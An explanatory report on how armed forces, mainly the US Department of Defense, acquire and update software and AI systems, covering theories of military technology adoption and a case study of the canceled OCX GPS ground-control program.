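# Software engineering capacity and military AI advantage

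## What software capacity is and how armed forces acquire software

Armed forces use software to fly aircraft, aim weapons, track supplies, pay staff and plan operations. Artificial intelligence (AI) also reaches them as software. Software capacity is a defense establishment's ability to specify software, build or buy it, test it, deploy it and continually update it. This capacity matters for military AI because a state may have access to excellent AI models and still fail to get them to its forces. In *Too Critical to Fail*, written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Patt argued that every AI capability depends on a robust ability to deploy and update software.

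The definition is close to one from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board's report *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019) called the ability to "develop, procure, assure, deploy, and continuously improve software" central to national defense. The US Department of Defense (which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) is a convenient example because the United States publishes its buying rules and its own criticisms of them.

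Software capacity has five parts, and a military can be strong in one and weak in another. The first is people, both engineers who write code and officials who can tell when a contractor is heading the wrong way. McQuade and colleagues think a government cannot supervise outsourced software without some software people of its own. The second is purchasing rules that let funding and contracts change as the work changes. The third is computing and data infrastructure, meaning servers, shared tools and usable data, which each US program has tended to build for itself. The fourth is testing, both for whether the software works and for whether an enemy can break into it. The fifth is a way for users to give developers feedback.

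That channel can be as simple as staff who visit users. The Defense Innovation Board's *Software Acquisition and Practices (SWAP) Study Vignettes* (2019) describes how the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization (JIDO), a Pentagon office that counters improvised bombs and similar threats, sent staff from one group of users in the field to the next to train them on its tools and find out what they still lacked. Nearly all of these staff had military experience. JIDO's developers then built what the users needed. The armed services or the Joint Chiefs of Staff still sometimes resisted the resulting tools, because the people who controlled deployment were not responsible for the requirement.

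### One program, bought two ways

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) uses an imaginary flight-planning program as its example of ordinary defense software. The program works out a fuel-saving route from the aircraft's performance, the weather and any closed airspace, and a mission planner checks the route before the crew gets it.

Under waterfall development, work goes through fixed stages in order, and users test the software only near the end. An air force that buys the flight planner this way first writes down everything it must do and sends the document through a joint approval process. Budget staff request money well in advance, in separate categories. The buying office invites bids and picks a prime contractor, which holds the main contract and manages the other suppliers. Coding begins only then, from a specification that may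 be several years old. Testers check the whole program against that specification in one long campaign, and a security official decides whether it may run on the network. Mission planners can then start using it. If they dislike it, their complaints inform the next version, which starts again from a written requirement.

Much of the time a military software program takes passes before anyone writes code, and more passes after the coding ends. McQuade and colleagues describe programs that spend years on requirements, bids and choosing a contractor. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB SWAP Program Visits Questions and Observations* (2019) notes that requirements were often five or more years old, and judges that software was reaching the field two to ten times more slowly than it could. That judgment is based on visits to a handful of programs, and the range is too wide to carry much weight.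 A firmer figure comes from the F-22 fighter, whose first retrofits took six years under the traditional process.

Authority to operate is the formal security approval that a program needs before it may run on a military network, and waiting for it can hold up software that already works. The buying office documents the system and its security controls, and an authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Compiling Advantage*, a memo by Lord and Patt for the Hudson Institute think tank, puts the wait at months or even years. It adds that one part of the department does not reliably accept another's approval, so the flight planner may have to go through the process again for each new system. The review is needed because a carelessly written program can open a whole network to an enemy. But officials review one fixed version, and their review is poor evidence about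 the version that replaces it a month later.

In iterative development, developers build the flight planner in small pieces, repeating the same steps many times. The Software Acquisition Pathway sets the main US rules for buying software this way. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) divides the pathway into a planning phase and an execution phase.

During planning, the command that wants the flight planner drafts a short, ranked statement of needs and skips most of the joint approval process. It also signs a user agreement with the program manager. The agreement commits working mission planners to spend time with the developers and specifies who decides which features come first and when a release is ready. A senior official reviews these documents, along with a purchasing strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate, and then lets the work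 begin.

During execution, the developers build the smallest version that does something useful, such as planning routes for a single type of aircraft. Mission planners try it and report problems, and the team reorders its tasks. The program must have a version fit for operations in use within one year of first committing money to development. It must then release new versions at least once a year, and users must judge at least once a year whether the software is worth what it costs. Testing is automated where practical. Under a continuous authority to operate, the official responsible for security approval approves the process that produces the software, including its built-in checks and monitoring, so new versions can go out without a full review each time.

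The time now goes into coding, testing and listening to users. JIDO recorded what happened to its own stages when it began to work like this:

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First security authorization of a system | 12 months | 3 months |
| First new code to deployment | 170 days | 12 days |
| Deployment once a system has its authorization | 23 days | 6 hours |
| Releases to users | 11 | 98 |

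These changes are large, but the figures are JIDO's own and cover only six months, and at least one of the percentages printed beside them is wrong (going from 11 releases to 98 is a rise of 791 percent, not 891). JIDO changed its teams, tools and security process together, so nobody can tell which change caused the improvement. More importantly, JIDO measured time from the first line of code, which leaves out requirements, budgets and contracts, where waterfall programs lose years. JIDO had to add staff to write feature forecasts for its budget superiors, and the Defense Innovation Board reports that JIDO's teams got little or no value from the forecasts.

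The pathway also suits some software better than others. Software embedded in a weapon can't enter service before the weapon does, so until then its yearly releases go only to a realistic test environment. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) used models of past defense projects to estimate that a first release finished within a year is unlikely to exceed about 28,000 equivalent lines of code, a measure that gives reused code only partial weight. That might be enough for a flight planner, but not for the core software of a fighter. Teams also can't put off some of the design work needed for safety and security to a later cycle.

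Programs can also adopt the pathway without changing much. O'Hearn and Smith (2026), drawing on the Software Engineering Institute's work with programs making the switch, report in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* that some teams had pasted their old, detailed requirements into the new short form. This matters more since March 2025, when the secretary made the pathway the preferred route for software in both business and weapon programs. According to *Software Acquisition*, guidance from DAU, the university that trains the department's buyers, programs still in planning should switch or adopt a hybrid. Those already delivering may continue as they are, but they need a plan to move their software to the pathway.

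The newest rules target delays that JIDO's timing did not count. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September 8, 2026, requires the department's branches to measure the full time from funding and contracting to operational use. Authorizing officials must also accept standard, shared security evidence, so that an approval for one network carries over to the next. It is too early to know whether officials will accept this evidence in practice.

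### Why hardware rules fit software badly

The older rules suited what the Pentagon was buying when it wrote them. McQuade and colleagues trace them to the Cold War and its aircraft carriers, fighters and submarines, which were expensive and lasted for decades. A shipyard has to settle the design of a hull before it cuts steel. Construction ends when the ship is finished, and repairs come years later, so it is natural to pay for the two from separate accounts.

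Software, unlike a ship, costs almost nothing to copy, so nearly all the expense is design, and design continues for as long as people use the program. An early specification therefore fixes choices before users have seen any of the program, when they know least about what they want.

Separate budgets for developing and maintaining software also cause delays. When the Defense Enterprise Accounting and Management System needed a software patch, financial managers and lawyers had to work out which parts were upgrades, paid for with research and development money, and which were upkeep, paid for with operations and maintenance money. Lord and Patt point out that the distinction meant nothing to the programmers, yet it delayed the work while the maintenance money was close to expiring. Congress had set up a trial of a single budget line for software, but when Lord and Patt wrote, the trial had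 not expanded beyond its original eight programs, and its managers had never given appropriators rigorous figures on whether it worked. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, promises senior program leaders more authority to move money.

Treating software as a finished product does the most harm once an enemy starts to adapt. The F-35 fighter's core software still comes mostly in large blocks that take years to plan, test and deliver. Lord and Patt blame early decisions to seek performance through a tightly integrated system, so the slow method did have some benefit.

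The old rules have more merit than reformers usually allow. Separate accounts help a legislature see what it is paying for, and McQuade and colleagues concede that the system was "intended to make sure that things would not move too quickly." They also exempt some software, such as engine controls and target tracking, from the push for speed because it needs long analysis and laboratory testing before anyone relies on it. For payroll or accounting, by contrast, they want the department to buy commercial programs unmodified and change its own procedures to fit them.

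### What an AI system adds

Lugo and Davis compare the flight planner with a second hypothetical program. It combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator, who makes the decision. This program needs everything the flight planner needed, and more.

The flight planner gets its weather data from an established supplier, but the targeting program has to learn from labeled data, which consists of examples that an expert has already marked correctly. Developers feed these examples to a model and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its errors are small. Somebody has to collect the examples, check their labels, protect them if they are secret, and obtain the right to reuse them.

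An image-recognition model needs more engineering work after its initial training because conditions change. An enemy repaints its vehicles, or the season turns, and new images no longer resemble the ones used in training. Engineers call the loss of accuracy drift. To correct it, a team must notice it, gather new examples and retrain the model. O'Hearn and Smith expect this to be hard to do on time, particularly when the data are classified and the team needs staff and resources that can handle them.

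Neural networks, the usual basis of modern AI, can't be checked by reading them the way a reviewer can read the flight planner's code and follow its logic. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), their behavior lies in up to billions of parameters that no human auditor can make sense of by reading. A tiny change in the input can also produce a large change in the output. Testers therefore have to assess the model statistically. Suppose they want to show that it errs less than 1 percent of the time. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percent. A clean run of 300 independent trials therefore gives roughly 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower, but only under the conditions tested. Testers need separate trials for night and rain, and new trials when the model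 is retrained. An enemy will also look for inputs that fool the model, which random trials may miss.

A targeting tool used near the front may have to run on local computers with a poor connection or none. Its speed then depends on those computers' chips, and updates arrive when the connection allows.

Better models also keep appearing, so a team should be able to replace the one it uses. O'Hearn and Smith advise buying modular systems for this reason. To replace models safely, the team needs a record of which data, parameters and code went into each release. Without that record, it cannot tell why a new version fails or return with confidence to one that worked.

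Lugo and Davis traced both imaginary programs through the planning documents that the pathway requires. For the flight planner, existing guidance was generally sufficient. For the targeting program, it was explicit only on testing, and only if the program office found the right supplementary documents. They rated the guidance partial on data, traceability, maintenance after fielding and human oversight. Much of the relevant policy exists, but it is scattered across documents that a busy office may never open. One person classified all the guidance, and the study covers only planning, so it identifies gaps in the guidance but does not test whether they cause problems in real programs.

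### The claim and its rivals

McQuade and colleagues hold that whoever fields software-based capability fastest will have the advantage in future conflicts. Lord and Patt call the ability to adapt software an emerging foundation of military advantage. These are advocates of reform, and Lord, as the Pentagon's head of acquisition, approved the 2020 pathway rules. Their view may well be right, but it needs a form in which it could turn out wrong:

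*Of two states with access to similar AI models, the one with more software capacity gains more military effect from them.*

An analyst testing whether software capacity gives armed forces an advantage in military AI has to measure capacity independently of who won, because inferring capacity from victory makes the claim impossible to refute. Suitable measures include the days from a user's complaint to a fix in the field, or the months from funding to first use. Military effect needs a separate measure, such as targets hit per sortie or the time from detecting a target to striking it. The claim fails if forces that update software slowly get as much out of the same models as forces that update it quickly, or if the difference disappears when the analyst compares states with similar industry and similar ways of fighting.

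Patt offers one roughly relevant comparison. Ukrainian units with their own programmers, who could change drone software themselves, reached about 50 percent "efficiency," while units that depended on companies struggled to reach 20 percent. It is unclear what "efficiency" means here. Units with programmers may also have had better pilots or more money, and a difference between units in one army is limited evidence of a difference between states.

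Several other things could explain why one state gets more from AI than another, most obviously access to models and chips. The claim assumes equal access to models, but real states differ, and a state short of chips can process data from fewer sensors even with the same model. Access may also substitute for software capacity, since a military can manage with fewer engineers if AI writes good code. The National Academies argued in 2025 that people must still decide what to build and review the result, though coding models have improved a great deal since. AI-written code would not by itself shorten a budget cycle or a security review.

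Industrial mass may outweigh better software. For example, a hundred thousand drones with outdated software may beat a thousand that were updated that morning. Doctrine, the way a force organizes and fights, could matter as much. If two armies have the same targeting tool, the one that lets a junior commander act on its recommendations will fire sooner than the one that sends each recommendation up to headquarters. Political will determines whether leaders allow the tool into combat and what losses they accept while it is still unreliable.

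These causes are hard to separate because rich states tend to have more of several of them at once. Causation can also run in reverse. A government that fears defeat may scrap its purchasing rules within a month, and its software capacity would then result from political will.

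## Theories of why some militaries gain more from new technology

Political scientists were debating why some militaries gain more than others from the same technology long before militaries adopted AI. Their theories emphasize different causes, so they differ on the role of software engineering capacity. In some theories it nearly determines who gains, while in others it is mostly a by-product of a country's industry.

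### Money and the willingness to reorganize

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory for earlier military innovations and applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Adoption capacity is the money and organizational change a military needs to use an innovation at scale. The financial requirement, called financial intensity, depends on what each unit costs and whether civilians buy the same technology. Organizational capital is a military's ability to change how it works. Horowitz expects more of it in forces that are young, spend heavily on research and define their main task broadly.

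An expensive innovation that fits existing routines helps rich militaries stay ahead, because few others can afford it. An innovation that requires new careers and a new idea of the job can hurt the leading military, whose senior officers were promoted for doing things the old way. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The US and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields that could strike on their own, and Britain lost its lead.

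Horowitz expects AI models to spread quickly and narrow the gap between militaries if the useful ones are close to civilian products. If the important ones have no civilian counterpart, as might be true of a program that coordinates a whole battle, the first military to build one could stay ahead for longer. The organizational demands also vary by use. Software that sorts drone video should be easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's career. Swarms of cheap drones that replace crewed aircraft should be harder to adopt because they threaten the pilots who run an air force.

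Events since 2018 look more like the commercial scenario. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the US military has added frontier language models to Maven, its targeting software. Horowitz considered only systems built for a single task.

The theory's weak point is that organizational capital is hard to measure until a military has tried to change, and Horowitz concedes that arguments from culture can become circular for this reason. One way to estimate it in advance is by an organization's age. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli objected to Horowitz's use of age for terrorist groups that might adopt suicide bombing, and proposed size as a better proxy for flexibility. Age and size can also give conflicting estimates for armies, since an old army may be small or a young one large.

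### Spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs other inventions and new ways of working before it produces large gains. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor, which in the United States took until the 1920s.

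Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, extended the argument to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology such as electricity adds to military power through many separate improvements, such as searchlights and radio, and through factories that turn out more weapons. Because civilians have far more uses for the technology than soldiers do, most of the engineers and most of the progress are in the civilian economy. A military therefore gains most if it can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. The size of the gain depends on the breadth of the engineering base, and a few star researchers can't make up for a narrow one.

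They test the theory on Britain and Russia before the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify, sponsoring research, training scientists and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical firm, and one of its two main armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had just twenty-five telephones. The Germans could follow Russian orders over the radio, and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, built a wartime radio intelligence service that broke German ciphers.

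Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its officers may have been slower to accept new technology. To test whether these differences explained Russia's lag, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have few civilian uses. Poverty or conservatism should have held Russia back there too, but it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and two of its classes were as good as any abroad.

The comparison is clever but imperfect. Submarines ran on electric batteries under water, and Russia depended on Germany for their diesel-electric engines. Eighteen boats also need far fewer trained people than a telephone network for a whole army, so Russia may just have been better at small projects. Ding and Dafoe accept that one case can't support much generalization. Ding has also been careful about the economic theory, saying in a podcast for the think tank ECIPE (2025) that the book does not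 try to explain everything about Britain's rise, only how technology contributed if it was the driving force.

Ding and Dafoe predict that AI's effects will be slow and broad. If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, those effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That now looks too slow, because much of electricity's delay came from training engineers and redesigning organizations, and AI can do a growing part of the engineering itself. Redesigning organizations may still take as long as it did then.

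Ding and Dafoe present their theory as a reply to the view that commercial technology levels the balance of power, citing Horowitz. Leveling was only one of Horowitz's scenarios, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. All three agree that a general-purpose technology can reach many countries quickly, but Ding and Dafoe deny that buying a dynamo, or today a language model subscription, amounts to using the technology well.

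### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, argue that it has become much harder for a rising state to catch up by copying the leader as weapons have grown more complex. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a rising state can catch up cheaply this way. Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's naval race with Britain between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempts to match US stealth fighters. China struggled even though it had advantages that Imperial Germany lacked, including foreign investment, global trade and large-scale cyberespionage.

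Jet engines are hard to copy from drawings because much of the knowledge needed to build them is tacit. It is practical experience that nobody has written down, spread over thousands of people. Mauro Gilli explained in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that impurities in a turbine blade or a coding error in the flight control software can ruin an aircraft, and that even a perfect part may corrode because of the metal next to it. So a copier has to master both the parts and how they work together.

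Software makes military technology even harder to copy. The Gillis wrote in War on the Rocks that even a fairly low rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code causes trouble in a modern fighter. At that rate, a million-line program would contain 5,900 defects, and anyone who stole the code would lack the people who know where to look for them. Their *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) lists aerospace software engineering among the fields in which China lagged.

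Their theory gives a mixed prediction for AI. A trained model is easier to copy than a turbine blade because it is a file, and anyone who obtains it can run an exact copy. The systems around the model would be hard to copy, such as the sensors that feed it and the weapons that act on its output. A state could therefore obtain a rival's model within days but take years to build an air defense network that uses it well.

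The theory has a poor record on simple weapons. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away," and that reliable drones were harder to build than most people had thought. According to Steckler, Ukraine now produces hundreds of thousands of drones a month. The Gillis were right that jamming would be a serious problem for drones and that using them well requires a communications network. But a drone that costs a few hundred dollars doesn't have to be reliable, because its operator can send another one.

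### Users, data and judgment

Jon Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) examines how militaries use software after they adopt it. It argues that an information system improves performance when the way an organization handles information fits the problem that the war presents. The fit depends on how stable that problem is and how far the organization standardizes its methods or lets users improvise.

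Lindsay uses Britain's air defense in 1940 as an example of central control that suited the problem. German bombers had to cross the sea, and a standard routine of radar stations, plotting rooms and radio orders worked well against them. Aviators planning flights in the 1990s had more varied needs. A group of US pilots and engineers built a mapping program called FalconView for ordinary personal computers, and it spread among aircrews while the official planning system lagged.

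A rigid organization is a poor fit for a changing enemy because it may see only what its system was set up to show. Too much improvisation is a poor fit for a stable problem because it leaves units with homemade tools that don't work together. For AI, this implies that rapid local updating is valuable against an enemy who keeps changing tactics, but can do harm in something like a shared air defense network. A critic could reply that it is easy to call a fit good after a battle has gone well. A fair test of the theory would require judging the fit before the battle.

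*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb, treats machine learning as a way to make predictions easier to produce. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether the truck in a picture carries ammunition. When one ingredient of a decision becomes easier to get, the others become more valuable, and Goldfarb and Lindsay say these are data and judgment, which means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. If a model gives a 90 percent chance that the truck carries ammunition, someone still has to decide whether a 10 percent chance of killing civilians is acceptable.

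Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that automation works best where the data are good and everyone agrees on the goal, as in some supply and maintenance work. Command and strategy suit it least, because there are few comparable wars to learn from and people disagree about aims. They expect an enemy to respond by corrupting data and confusing commanders, which could make wars longer and less decisive.

The argument still applies as models improve. An official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, cited by Steckler, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. If an officer spent five minutes thinking about each target, 5,000 targets would take about 417 hours every day. The military is now short of people with the authority and knowledge to decide, rather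 than analysts. Letting models make the value judgments too would end this shortage, but it would also remove the human judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay think the outcome depends on.

### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Place of software capacity | Finding that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Close to decisive where AI requires reorganization | Old, rigid forces reorganize around AI as readily as flexible ones |
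| Diffusion (Ding and Dafoe) | Depends on civilian engineers and industry | A state with few AI engineers uses AI well throughout its forces |
| Complexity (Gilli and Gilli) | One of many skills needed to make parts work together | A newcomer quickly matches the leader's most complex weapons from stolen designs |
| Fit between users and problem (Lindsay) | Matters most when the enemy keeps changing and users can alter their tools | Units that adapt their own software do no better against a changing enemy |
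| Data and judgment (Goldfarb and Lindsay) | Delivers the model, while data and commanders limit the gain | Forces with poor data and weak commanders gain as much as the rest |

In all of these theories, software capacity alone is not enough to give a military an advantage. Horowitz and Lindsay come closest to Lord and Patt's view of its importance, since both expect militaries with the same technology to get very different results. In Ding and Dafoe's view, a defense ministry will gain little from reforming its purchasing rules if its country is short of engineers.

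The theories disagree most clearly about a rich country with excellent engineers and a set way of fighting, for which diffusion theory predicts good results and adoption-capacity theory predicts trouble. One such case is the US Army's attempt to pair drones with Apache attack helicopters, which Steckler describes partly from his own service. In Iraq in 2006, a task force treated drones as combat power in their own right. The brigade's commander said that pairing them with Apaches raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014, the Army put Shadow drones under its helicopter units and used them to extend what the pilots could see. Some units deployed without the drones, but the Army continued the program until 2025.

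Steckler blames a culture that ranked drones below helicopters, as Horowitz would predict. But the Shadow drone was also old, slow to launch, and unable to fly in weather that an Apache could handle, so a better drone might have succeeded under the same officers.

Another of his examples fits Lindsay's theory better. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an available AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A military with enough software capacity can deliver such an update, but its captains may still not trust it in combat.

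### What slow approval costs

Suppose a developer finishes a version of an AI system, officials take *L* months to approve it, and a new version reaches the field every *T* months. The system is *L* months old on the day it enters service. By the day its successor replaces it, it is *L* + *T* months old. Its average age in the field is the midpoint:

*average age = L + T/2*

For example, if approval takes 18 months and releases come every 12 months, the average age is 18 + 6 = 24 months. If approval takes half a month and releases come every month, the average age is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 month.

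The two approval times roughly match what happened in Ukraine. Steckler reports that testing and approval of unmanned systems there took one to two years on average before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. The release intervals are invented. The slow case assumes that officials can review two versions at once. If they had to finish one before starting the next, releases could come no faster than every 18 months, and the average age would rise to 27 months.

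Another assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic, is that the best available models double in some measured ability every six months. The slow force's 24-month-old model is then four doublings behind, a factor of 16, while a one-month-old model is behind by a factor of about 1.12. If ability doubled only once a year, the slow force would be behind by a factor of 4. Most of the 24 months comes from approval, so halving the approval time would save the slow force nine months, while doubling the frequency of releases would save three.

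A model that is 16 times as capable does not make a force 16 times as strong. If finding and striking a target takes an hour, including 20 minutes of image analysis, a model that works 16 times as fast cuts the analysis to 75 seconds. The whole process still takes about 41 minutes, because the aircraft has to fly as far and the commander has to think as long as before. The force can strike targets about 1.45 times as fast, but only if it has enough aircraft and bombs for the extra targets.

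The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows a similar gap. Steckler reports more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, although Maven could reportedly process 5,000 a day. Neither the strikes nor the processing capacity brought strategic success. Processing targets faster doesn't help a government work out which ones would make the other side give in.

The ability that doubles may also be one the force can't use. Small drones can't carry the computers that the largest models need, and the best object detection models that run on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. For other tasks, a small delay matters more than one would expect from the factor. If an enemy changes its jamming this week, a drone with last month's software may miss every time.

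The formula does not account for the benefits of approval. Officials who take 18 months may find faults that a two-week check would miss, and Ding has a separate theory linking military accidents to how armed forces develop software. A two-week approval makes more sense for a cheap drone than for a missile defense system.

### The case against putting software capacity first

Contractors can do the work of many of the engineers a military lacks. Commercial AI firms already supply models to armed forces, and they can pay engineers more than a defense ministry can. Militaries have long struggled to keep technical experts. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer and inventor quoted by Ding and Dafoe, complained in 1896 that most of the Navy's electrical experts had left for civilian jobs. But a contractor can't approve its own software for a secret network, give itself access to classified data, or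 order a unit to try the product and report back. A foreign supplier may also stop delivering when the military needs it most. Russia imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments before 1914, and its own industry could not make them when the war cut off imports. Buying works best for a state that already has officials to direct the work and a supplier at home or in a dependable ally.

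Late adopters can also copy other militaries' technology, and they can copy simple systems quickly. Steckler recounts how a small American company, SpektreWorks, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed attack drone, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and had its version in combat less than a year later. In this case, the richer military copied the poorer one. The Gillis reply that complex systems require experience that can't be stolen, but this applies much less to cheap drones or AI models than to fighter jets.

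But easy copying makes a state's own speed in approving and releasing software more important. Suppose a state takes six months to obtain its rival's newest model, then approves and releases software as quickly as the fast force in the illustration. The models it fields are seven months old on average. The rival that invented them takes 18 months to approve a model and releases software yearly, so its fielded models are 24 months old on average, and the copier is ahead, at least in models. If copying were instant, approval and release would account for the entire difference in age between the two forces' models.

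Mass and industry are a harder problem for the software argument. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and Steckler puts China's share of the world's commercial drone market at over 80 percent. A state that can't get batteries and motors will run out of drones however good its software is. British industry had supplied the country with just 154 airplanes when war broke out in 1914, but was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe partly answer this problem by arguing that a general-purpose technology also raises factory output, as cheap electricity did in both world wars. AI may do the same, but that gain would come through civilian industry and depend little on how well a defense ministry handles software. Better software can still multiply the effect of a drone fleet by making each drone more likely to hit, but in a long war between states of very different industrial size,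 the multiplier would have to be very large to change the result.

Finally, a government that is fighting for survival can discard its peacetime rules. Ukraine did so, and its approval times fell sharply. The United States set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor and gave it broad power over industry. If every state would do the same, peacetime differences in software capacity might disappear soon after a war began.

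Steckler thinks a total war with an equal opponent would remove most barriers but not all. Budget disputes and paperwork would go first, and military culture would stop being a barrier once the losses became obvious. Component shortages would remain, as would the work of training people and fitting new systems into a large force. Ukraine badly needed F-16 fighters, and the United States agreed to their transfer in May 2023, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine took several more months to use them consistently. Haste can also cause losses, as when the US rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. Mauro Gilli made the broader point that determination does not remove every barrier. He told Gady that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s, and had spent more than $20 billion in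 a decade, without solving its problems by 2019.

Ukraine is also an unusual case because it has had years to adapt. In a six-week war, forces would fight mostly with the software and habits they started with. Peacetime capacity could matter even without a war, since bargaining theory holds that states settle disputes partly according to how each expects a war would turn out.

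## Case studies of software programs that overran or failed

Armed forces build most of their software in peacetime, under ordinary rules, and US auditors and testers have published detailed accounts of programs that went badly. These cases are good evidence of how programs fail, step by step, but not of how often they fail, because auditors rarely write at length about programs that went smoothly.

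### OCX, the GPS ground system

The Global Positioning System (GPS) depends on a ground control system, made mostly of software, that tracks the satellites and corrects their signals. A receiver works out its position from the time those signals take to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is off by a millionth of a second makes the measured distance wrong by about 300 meters.

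The US Air Force decided to replace this system with the Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX, which would run a new generation of satellites, GPS III, and let forces use M-code, a military signal that is harder to jam. *GPS* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the fullest account of OCX's early years. Two companies built competing prototypes from 2007, and in February 2010 the Air Force gave Raytheon an $886 million development contract. The Air Force expected the two main blocks of software in August 2015 and March 2016. When development formally began in 2012, it estimated that the whole program, including earlier research and management, would cost $3.5 billion.

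The Air Force signed the contract before Raytheon had completed a preliminary design. It wanted to stop paying two companies, and the satellites' development contract was already 21 months ahead. By the design review in August 2011, the program had spent over $1 billion. Raytheon planned to write the software in eight iterations, but the review covered only the two it had finished. Raytheon had assigned requirements to the other six only at a high level, and it moved difficult work into them as problems appeared.

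The two sides also misunderstood each other about cybersecurity. Earlier military programs had routinely received waivers from some of the security rules, and Raytheon expected the same for OCX, but the Air Force granted none. Raytheon officials told GAO that the company did not understand how much the rules required until as late as 2013. Its programmers had also used open-source code without making sure that it met the rules, which the Air Force discovered in an audit in August 2012, two and a half years into the contract. Raytheon said the contract did not specify how extensively it had to scan such code.

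The first GPS III satellite looked likely to be ready before OCX, so in January 2012 the Air Force moved the launch functions forward into a new Block 0, and Raytheon had to redo its development plan. The hurry was largely unnecessary, because the satellite was late too. By 2015 the Air Force expected it in May 2017, three years after the original date. An earlier audit, GAO's *Global Positioning System*, had found that no single authority was responsible for coordinating the satellites, ground system and receivers, and that officials had diverted money from ground programs to fix problems with the satellites.

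In February 2012 an independent review team predicted that Block 1 would be two years late, but two months later the Air Force told its superiors to expect a delay of 11 months. In September 2013 the Air Force reported a slip of two months. That November it ordered Raytheon to pause development and redo much of the systems engineering, which is the work of dividing requirements among the parts of a system. By 2015 the contract had grown to $1.98 billion, and the Air Force expected Block 1 in July 2019.

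Basic engineering discipline was also poor. Developers worked on computers with different hardware and operating system versions, so software that ran on one needed rework before it ran on another. Raytheon blamed this partly on an Air Force requirement meant to save money on hardware. Reviewers often checked code separately rather than in the meetings the plan called for, and testers later found an abnormally high number of faults in code that had passed review. In July 2015, the backlog of open defects was more than three times what the program had predicted five months earlier.

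Raytheon delivered Blocks 1 and 2 of OCX in July 2025. The Space Force, which by then ran GPS, accepted them with several deviations and waivers. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), one of the unmet requirements was for accurate timing, and officials planned to have the old system correct satellite clock drift during the coming tests. Those tests connected OCX to the rest of GPS and covered some functions for the first time, such as moving satellites in orbit. The list of defects grew. Colonel Stephen Hobbs, whose unit operates GPS, said the problems "would put current GPS military and civilian capabilities at risk."

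Two studies in the autumn of 2025 compared finishing OCX with modifying the old system, and officials concluded that finishing OCX was much riskier. The Pentagon canceled OCX on April 17, 2026, before it had taken control of the satellites. The announcement, U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), put the cost at about $6.27 billion as of January. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives more than $7 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *More Problems Found in RTX’s GPS Satellite Control System* (2026) called it a $7.6 billion program. The totals probably differ in how they treat inflation and money not yet spent. Even the lowest is 79 percent above the $3.5 billion estimate.

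In *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges*, Breaking Defense reports that Raytheon's parent company, RTX, said it had delivered the system in 2025 and kept supporting it afterward. The customer had made the work harder by changing its requirements. Company officials estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements in force at the design review had changed by mid-2012.

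While OCX was delayed, the Air Force and later the Space Force improved the old ground system in small steps for ten years. According to GAO, one of these steps, M-code Early Use, modified the old system to broadcast a limited version of the new signal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* reports that the Space Force never fully used the features of its GPS III satellites without OCX, but that Lockheed Martin's additions to the old system let users use M-code.

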